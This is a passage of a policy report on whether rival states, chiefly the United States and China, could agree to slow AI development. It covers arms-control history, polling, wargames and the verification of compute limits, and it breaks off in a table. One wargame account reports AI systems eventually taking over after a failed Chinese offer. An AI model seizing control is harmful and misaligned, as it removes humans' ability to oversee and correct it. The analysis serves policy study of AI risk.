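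The United States set out its objections in *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008), a paper that the Conference on Disarmament circulated. The treaty had no means of verification, and the American government doubted that any could work. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it, and it is hard to tell from the ground which it is doing. The draft also allowed states to develop, test and keep ground-based missiles like the one China had used, so China would have kept an existing weapon while the United States gave up a possible future one.

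Six years later, Russia and China submitted a revised version, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014). It still had no verification system and no ban on ground-based weapons. It came two weeks after the European Union had finished consultations on a voluntary code of conduct for space, and The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* argues that this timing was no coincidence. If so, Russia and China may have offered the treaty partly to compete with the European proposal.

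The American ambassador, Robert Wood, called the new draft treaty on space weapons "fundamentally flawed" in September 2014, as SpaceNews reported. In 2018 another American official called it "hollow and hypocritical", according to AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018). The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so American opposition was enough to stop it.

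The roles later reversed when the United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and asked others to do the same. In December, 155 countries supported the idea in the UN General Assembly, but Russia and China voted against it, saying it did nothing about weapons in orbit. Each side wanted to restrict the weapons that worried it most and leave its own options open.

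### Which conditions recur?

The table lists the two naval proposals separately because they involved different rivals. It also lists missile defence and MIRVs separately, because the same two rivals agreed to limit missile defence but not MIRVs.

| Proposal | Who was ahead, and who seemed to be | Who proposed what | Reply and main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms freeze, 1898–1899 | France in field guns, mostly in secret; Russia wrongly thought Germany had quick-firing guns | Russia: freeze troops and budgets | Refused; hard to define and check, and few wanted limits | Quick-firing guns spread everywhere |
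| Naval holiday, 1912–1913 | Britain, as both sides knew | Britain: both skip a year of building | Refused; Germany's leaders wanted a bigger fleet | Race continued until the war |
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States over Japan, as all three knew | United States: fixed ratios and a building holiday | Accepted; Japan saved money and gained limits on Pacific bases | Lasted until the end of 1936 |
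| Atomic weapons, 1946 | United States, but nobody knew for how long | United States: control first. Soviet Union: disarmament first | Both refused; each feared the other's sequence | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Missile defence, 1967–1972 | Soviet Union in defences, United States at first in missiles | United States: limit defences | Refused in 1967; accepted once missile numbers had evened out and both had defences to limit | Lasted until 2002 |
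| MIRVs, 1970 | United States, as both sides knew | Each proposed a different ban | Both refused; each version favoured its author | Both deployed them |
| Joint Moon flight, 1961–1963 | Soviet Union in early spaceflight; it seemed to be racing to the Moon but was not | United States: go together | Mixed signals, then no deal; probably fear of exposing weakness | Americans landed alone in 1969 |
| Weapons in space, 2008–2018 | United States, as most governments believed | Russia and China: ban weapons in orbit | Refused; no verification, and ground-based weapons exempt | No treaty |

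Eight proposals are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and they are not a random sample, because historians remember dramatic failures and signed treaties better than undocumented restraint. Several things also changed at once in each case, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 1922, for example, Japan had money problems, a cooperative navy minister and a concession on bases. For some decisions, including Khrushchev's, the best evidence about motives comes from people who spoke long afterwards.

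Both successful agreements limited things that each government could count without sending inspectors into the other's territory, since battleships and large radars are hard to hide. This was not enough by itself. Germany could count British battleships just as easily in 1912, but the two countries failed to agree on limits.

The successful deals also compensated the side that accepted less. Japan took a smaller fleet in exchange for safer waters, and the United States took fewer missile launchers in 1972 while keeping its lead in MIRVs. Compensation can make a deal possible, but it can also shift the race to other weapons, as it did when Japan and its rivals built cruisers and the superpowers built warheads.

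Refusing limits also risked an expensive race in both cases. Japan could not afford to race against American shipyards, and the Soviet Union faced a possible race against American electronics. Both threats were weaker than they appeared, because Congress might not have funded them. Churchill's threat to build two ships for every extra German one was more believable, but it failed because German leaders cared more about their fleet than about its cost.

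Proposals failed most predictably when they restricted something that one side had and the other did not. This was true of the Soviet plan for atomic bombs, both proposals on MIRVs and the draft treaty on space weapons. The American plan of 1946 had a similar problem, since it would have restricted Soviet research before it affected American bombs.

Whether the proposer was ahead or behind explains less about whether a proposal succeeded. Proposals from the state that was ahead failed in 1912 and 1946, and proposals from the state that was behind failed in 1899, 1946 and 2008. The best example of a successful offer from behind is missile defence. The United States first asked for limits when it had no working system and got them five years later, after it had started to build one, though it was never behind overall. None of the states that were behind stopped first and waited for the Leader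 to respond, so these cases do not test pausing from behind. Unilateral moratoria on nuclear tests come closer to doing so.

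## How do governments and publics judge an offer that comes from a rival?

People judge an offer partly by who makes it. In the 1980s the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They described the same plan to everyone but attributed it to different sources. When the source was President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of people said the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent for unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

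This is reactive devaluation, and in that survey it came mostly from distrust of the adversary. Attributing the proposal to Reagan instead of the analysts raised support by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36.

Distrusting a rival's offer is partly reasonable. A passer-by who cannot work out how a plan would affect two missile forces may take Gorbachev's support as a sign that it helps Moscow. But it is a mistake to assume that whatever helps Moscow must hurt Washington, since both can gain from a reduction. People may also care more about what they would give up than about what they would get.

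Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same effect with real peace plans. Israeli Jews thought less of a plan their own government had written when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it. This may be partly because people interpret the same terms differently depending on who they think wrote them, which the researchers explored in a further study.

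People can also judge a proposal more harshly because they distrust the politicians at home who made it. Jewish hawks, like Arab respondents, thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not. If an American president reached a deal with Beijing, the other party's voters could react the same way.

People judge an offer by how the rival responds to it, as well as by who wrote it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about an Israeli concession, and their opinion of it depended on whether they were told the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A neutral messenger can also help. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (1999) reports that an appeal did better with Israeli Jews when it came from an American than when it came from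 a Palestinian, though the size of the difference varied between hawks and doves. A Laggard's plan might therefore be received better if a third country presented it.

### How officials read their rivals

The participants in these experiments had no advisers and little time, and their answers had no consequences. Officials can ask experts what a proposal would do, which should make them rely less on who proposed it. But many officials have spent their careers watching the rival for deception, which may make them more suspicious of its offers.

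Specialists seem to pay attention to behaviour. In one experiment, researchers described an imaginary rising power to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to members of the public. Aid and investment policies that supported the existing international order generally reduced their sense of threat more than reassuring statements did. Statements reduced it further when the behaviour matched them.

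American officials were slow to trust Gorbachev's proposals. A 1986 internal paper in the Reagan Library notes his complaint that nobody was taking them seriously. It also suggests that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had designed one new proposal to appeal to western Europeans. An intelligence assessment in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* warned that his campaign for radical arms control could strengthen the Soviet military even without an agreement.

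Gorbachev did want to influence Western opinion, so the officials were not simply prejudiced, but he also had motives they could not easily see. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages, starting with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, he thought Reagan might accept because Reagan also hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Soviet military leaders had drafted the plan, and by adopting it Gorbachev "trapped" them into supporting deep cuts.

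Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that officials believe a rival's offer when its leaders take this kind of risk with their own political position, for example by acting against the interests of their military. Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States between 1955 and 1988, and judged that American officials read five correctly and four wrongly. They misjudged the Soviet Union's 1956 announcement that it would cut 1.2 million troops but understood its announcement of a cut of the same size in 1960, so size alone cannot explain their reactions. Bowen chose the nine cases to test this theory, so five out of nine is not a general success rate.

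### When is an offer informative?

A rival can learn about a state's intentions from its offer of restraint only if a state that planned to cheat would be less likely to make that offer. Kydd (2000) modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. In the model, each state is unsure whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it, and can try to show its own intentions by taking a risk. The main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

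Suppose the Leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Laggard would keep a pause. In the stag-hunt example, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure before holding back made sense. Assume that a sincere Laggard would certainly offer a pause, and that a cheating one would do so with probability *m*. After hearing the offer, the Leader should put the chance that it is sincere at

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*m*)

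If a cheat would always make the offer, *m* is 1 and the Leader's confidence stays at 40 per cent. The confidence rises above two-thirds only if *m* is below one-third.

A state can signal that it is sincere by accepting a condition that would hurt a cheat more. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a sincere state and 14 to a cheat, which also gains a head start. If admitting inspectors means a loss of 2 for a sincere state and 15 for a cheat, because the inspectors would find its secret programme, the sincere state still gains 8 from the deal and the cheat loses 1. A condition that hurt both equally would have to impose a loss of more than 14 to deter the cheat, and the sincere state would then refuse it too.

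Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for it.

#### Why a pause may be a weak signal from the Laggard

A Laggard that is short of compute gives up little by pausing, so a state planning to cheat could also promise to pause, then use the time to build chips or continue its work in secret. The Leader would learn more if the Laggard stopped a project that was already under way or let outsiders count its chips. In Bowen's terms, an order that angered China's military or its largest AI companies would also be more convincing than one they welcomed.

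A Laggard that stops for a month loses only a month, but one that stays stopped for a year while the Leader carries on has probably given up something it wanted. A longer unilateral halt is therefore better evidence of sincerity, though a state that relies on a long halt to prove its sincerity may fall far behind before anyone believes it.

A Leader has the opposite problem, since it must show that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the Leader's rivals may only need to believe this until the strategic situation changes, for example because they have gained other advantages.

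### Small steps that invite a response

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without much trust on either side. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A state that follows it does the following:

1. It announces that it wants to reduce tension, and describes each step before taking it.
2. It takes a small step that the rival can check, on the promised date, without waiting for a promise in return.
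3. It invites the rival to respond, but lets the rival choose how.
4. It continues with other small steps for a while, even if the rival does nothing.
5. It keeps enough strength to retaliate, answers any exploitation in proportion, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates.

This differs from the grim trigger because one bad response does not end the process. It also differs from pausing from behind because the state never gives up anything it needs for its security.

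A small step is weak evidence of good faith because a cheat can take it too, but repeated steps may make up for this. In the example above, suppose that each step would deter one cheat in five. The Leader's confidence rises only from 40 to 45 per cent after one step, but it passes two-thirds after five. This works only if each new step deters some of the remaining cheats. A patient cheat that expected a large enough prize at the end would take all five steps.

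In 1978, Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory tests of these ideas. Most used games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the experimenters could control one player's moves and messages. Players cooperated more when the other side announced that it meant to cooperate, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Keeping power equal protected the conciliatory player from exploitation, which is less encouraging for a Laggard.

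The main objection to the laboratory evidence is that players risk only points or a little money, can usually recover from a mistake, and do not answer to generals or voters. The experiments show that people can respond to conciliation, but they are much weaker evidence that a government will do so when its survival may be at stake.

### Halts to nuclear testing

Governments have tried something like Osgood's method with nuclear tests. Large explosions are easy to detect from a distance, and a state can stop and restart testing without giving up the weapons it already has. The Soviet Union stopped testing before the United States in 1958, 1985 and 1991. The 1958 halt is the closest historical case to a Laggard stopping first, because the United States then had far more nuclear weapons.

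#### 1958–1961: an unwritten moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by stopping. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, and the American tests went ahead.

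People in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout, and in the summer of 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by that date and did not stop until early November. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went almost three years without testing, although they had signed no agreement.

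At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful explosion ever produced. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union broke no treaty. Eisenhower had said in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France, an American ally, had tested in 1960. But the Soviet preparations must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating, which showed that a state could observe a moratorium while preparing to end it.

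#### 1963: the Leader takes a step

Kennedy made the next attempt in a speech on 10 June 1963. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union, announced talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Both superpowers had completed large atmospheric series the year before, so this promise also required little of the United States at first. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Soviet authorities largely stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts.

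The Moscow talks began on 15 July and took ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans had asked for seven a year and the Soviets had offered three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

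The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that Kennedy's approach was a successful trial of Osgood's ideas. The sequence of events fits his argument, but the speech was not the only possible cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and the two sides had been discussing a test ban for years. The United States, which moved first, also had more weapons than the Soviet Union.

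#### 1985–1987: Washington declines

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in number of warheads, though its economy was much weaker. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviets had just completed an intensive round of tests, that America still needed to test new warheads, and that existing verification methods were not good enough.

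Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and with each extension the Soviet Union gave up more testing. In July 1986 he also let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which a government planning secret tests there would not have wanted. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped arrange this. Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) describes him as extremely influential with Soviet leaders. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) explains that a small group of Soviet experts close to Gorbachev knew his initiatives would also have to work in Washington, so they sought partners in American non-governmental organisations.

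The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests during a Soviet pause in testing that lasted almost 19 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. Its restraint had lasted long enough to be fairly convincing, but a signal of sincerity cannot persuade a government that prefers to continue, and the Reagan administration wanted to test whatever the Soviet Union did.

Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, and the American Congress imposed one a year later. By then, the relationship between the two countries had changed more than his offer had. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and few Americans still considered Russia an enemy.

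### Would voters accept slower AI if China slowed too?

Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans or Chinese in 2025 or 2026 how they would judge an offer from the other country. Most have asked Americans whether they want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly or China gains an advantage. Anyone who would accept those terms should find a slowdown easier to accept if China slowed down too, so these polls may understate support for a mutual arrangement, but they don't measure how people would react if Beijing proposed it.

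In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten wanted to move quickly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

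In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, however, most voters in another of the firm's surveys had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, which suggests that many Americans want both safety and the lead.

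By autumn 2026, support for slower AI development was broad in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults held that view, while 8 per cent thought progress was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

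Support for a complete stop depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters compared several policies in pairs. A ban on more powerful systems until research proved them safe beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 per cent of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, but some might have preferred standards if offered that choice.

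If people devalued a Chinese proposal on AI as strongly as pedestrians once devalued Gorbachev's plan, support would fall by 36 points, for example from 64 per cent to 28. This is only an illustration, because judging a plan to be fair is not the same as supporting it. But there are reasons to expect some loss of support. In an American Compass survey of 1,000 Americans in May 2026, 70 per cent thought the Chinese Communist Party controlled both China's private companies and its military. Many of them would therefore see a promise from a Chinese AI company as a promise from the party.

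Many Americans also disagree with the experts about who is ahead. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that three times as many thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. The gap was wider among women, of whom 41 per cent named China and 7 per cent the United States. Voters who think China is ahead might see a Chinese offer to freeze AI as an attempt to protect its lead, the suspicion that a Laggard's offer is supposed to avoid.

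A 2018 survey came closer to the question of mutual restraint. Researchers asked Americans whether their country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents agreed weakly with this and with a statement that the United States should invest more in military AI, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Opinions on the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who supported cooperation were not noticeably more opposed to military investment.

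#### The Chinese public

There is less evidence about Chinese opinion, and none of these studies concerns a pause in AI. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments on economic cooperation in the United States and China and found Americans more critical of it than Chinese respondents. Schweinberger's explanation is that citizens of a declining power worry more about unequal gains. If the same is true of AI, American voters may object more to a limit that lets China catch up than to one that preserves the American lead.

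*Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports 2025 surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and its partners. In these surveys, 48 per cent of Chinese respondents preferred shared global leadership and 41 per cent preferred Chinese dominance, while 66 per cent of Americans preferred shared leadership. A separate survey experiment on climate policy found strong Chinese support for cutting emissions whether or not other countries did the same. Climate is an easier case than a technology race, because a country that cuts emissions alone does not risk losing a race. Chinese leaders also face no national election that would turn such opinions into policy.

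### What players do in simulated AI crises

Policy exercises let officials and experts respond in detail to a rival's AI programme. According to Girven, RAND held 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of a scenario in which American players learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also recommended more aggressive action if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.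 Their reactions fit the game-theory models, but the sessions did not test how they would respond to a Chinese offer to slow down.

In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

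The AI Futures Project has run a tabletop exercise that comes closer to a Laggard's offer. In one version, the American government feared losing control of AI and led an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. China accepted the pause because the United States would probably have won the race otherwise. People stayed in control of AI. In the other version, China feared losing control and proposed the restraint, but it could not persuade the United States, and AI systems eventually took over.

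The Chinese side had less compute, less international influence and only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. One of the organisers thought it could have bargained more aggressively, and a player wanted to try again with an earlier push for a deal. The game illustrates how a sincere offer from the side that is behind could fail. The Leader did not share the fear that had prompted the offer, and the Laggard had nothing else that the Leader wanted. However, this was a single game in which people acted out their own expectations, so it cannot predict what governments will do.

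## What would an AI agreement limit, and how could each side check?

An AI agreement would have to specify what both states must stop doing and how each could tell that the other had stopped. Rivals rarely agree on limits, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. A state can address that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the harder problem is what else the inspectors would learn. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

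In the model, one state can secretly try to arm. Let *λ* be the chance that its effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that the other state detects an unsuccessful effort, and *k* the cost of trying. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if the deal collapses, *S* is what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race, and *δ* is the discount factor. A deal without inspectors is possible only if

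*δ*(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state would lose it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If *δ* is 0.95, *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 0.2, *S* is 3 and *G* is 10, the deal requires about a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Suppose spies and satellites provide only a 30 per cent chance. Inspectors might raise it to 80 per cent, but there would still be no agreement if their findings also made an attack more attractive than the deal.

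Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The limits on battleships and most Cold War agreements avoided the problem because they covered weapons each side could monitor without inspectors.

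In AI, inspectors could expose a model's weights, which is a greater risk for the Leader because it has more worth stealing.

### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that it depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals more secrets. They applied these two criteria to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

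| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles to checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

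Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, and the United States no longer asked for inspections. With satellites, the distinction blurred in the 1970s as repair craft and weapons became hard to tell apart, and talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed three times.

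Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone", the group of technologies with almost no agreements. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the possession of a technology. But a state could then respond only after the damage is done, which is little help against an irreversible loss of control.

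Their conclusion is less discouraging for a limit on the size of training runs. Such a limit applies to both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would need to distinguish training a large new model from running existing ones, which is more like checking whether a nuclear plant is making fuel or bomb material. But the same data centres may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so inspections would still risk exposing secrets.

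### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle daily operations.

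The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It sets these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
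- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is banned.

These limits are strict enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum compute to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a safety margin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed treaties, whose bans start at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

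To enforce the limits, each state would have 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities. The requirement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would register the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractically slow for a group just below the limit.

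The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models with the same compute. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

#### What happens to a violator

A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb data centres, and the other members would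 agree not to treat this as aggression. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first.

The council's consensus rule is the weak point. As the text stands, China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. In a serious dispute, Washington and Beijing would therefore have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the threat of force. Each might doubt that the other would bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres.

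A detailed treaty can also break down slowly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent, because of its precise technical rules and elaborate checks. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty and accused the United States of not complying.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would keep its better existing models and have more chips to run them on, but could not use those chips to train a better generation. A Laggard could welcome this, but the Leader would need to fear the race a great deal to accept it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree.

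### Narrower agreements

Two governments that would reject a long halt might still accept a more limited agreement. How much it would help depends on the source of the danger. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. Halting training removes the training danger at once, but the danger from models already in use falls only as safety research accumulates. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at any later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

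A slower release schedule would mainly address the danger from released models. The two states might agree, for example, that their companies would wait six months between finishing a model and selling access to it. Anyone could see an early release, so this would be one of the easiest rules to check. But laboratories could keep training models and use the unreleased ones for their own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin. The Leader's advantage might therefore grow without the other state seeing it.

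An agreement could go further and set a timetable for capability. Gan describes Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan also makes research transparent, which would probably help the Laggard catch up.

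The two states could instead agree to pause only when a danger sign appears, such as a model that can carry out AI research without human help. The draft treaty includes a limited version of this, in which its technical body could stop an approved training run that showed worrying abilities or behaviour. A separate agreement of this kind would be easy to sign because neither state would give up anything at first. But the Leader would probably reach the danger sign first, and would then have a reason to hide it or argue that the test was wrong.

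An agreement on common safety tests would be even less restrictive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would need to confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed. Even perfect compliance would not help if the tests measured the wrong thing, and Baker and colleagues note that it remains difficult to choose rules that reduce the danger.

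The most ambitious alternative is a joint laboratory, in which both states build advanced AI together and give up their separate projects. It resembles the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Scher and colleagues suggest a global project under common monitoring as one possible way to end a halt. A joint laboratory would remove much of the reason to race, but scientists from each side would learn the other's methods, and the Laggard would learn more than the Leader. If the partnership collapsed, the Laggard would keep much of that knowledge.

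| Design | Effect on the gap | What each side must monitor | How a cheat might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Stops the Leader from extending its lead; existing models stay unequal | Chips, training runs and research | Unregistered chips, unexplained power use or an informant |
| Slower release schedule | Leaves the private gap free to widen | Public products and use inside companies | An early release is obvious; internal use is not |
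| Timetable for capability | Preserves it during the pause, but shared research narrows it | Compute, training runs and research | A model better than its declared training can explain |
| Pause on danger signs | Preserves it if both stop; closes it if only the Leader does | Tests of every advanced model, including unreleased ones | Behaviour that does not match the reported results |
| Common safety tests | Mostly leaves it free to change | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Differences between the two |
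| Joint laboratory | Closes it inside the laboratory | Whether either side has a separate project | Missing chips or researchers |

### Finding the chips

Most of these designs depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, then track it through testing, packaging, shipping and installation in a declared data centre. This would be possible because few companies can make the necessary equipment and parts. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. China's chip industry is outside most of this supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

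Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it had located held only about 15 per cent of the total. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

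Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. That study is the main evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Satellite images also give only rough chip counts. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, has a wide range.

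The table compares how visible a site is with how quickly it could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed using 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assumed for 16 chips.

| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 hours |
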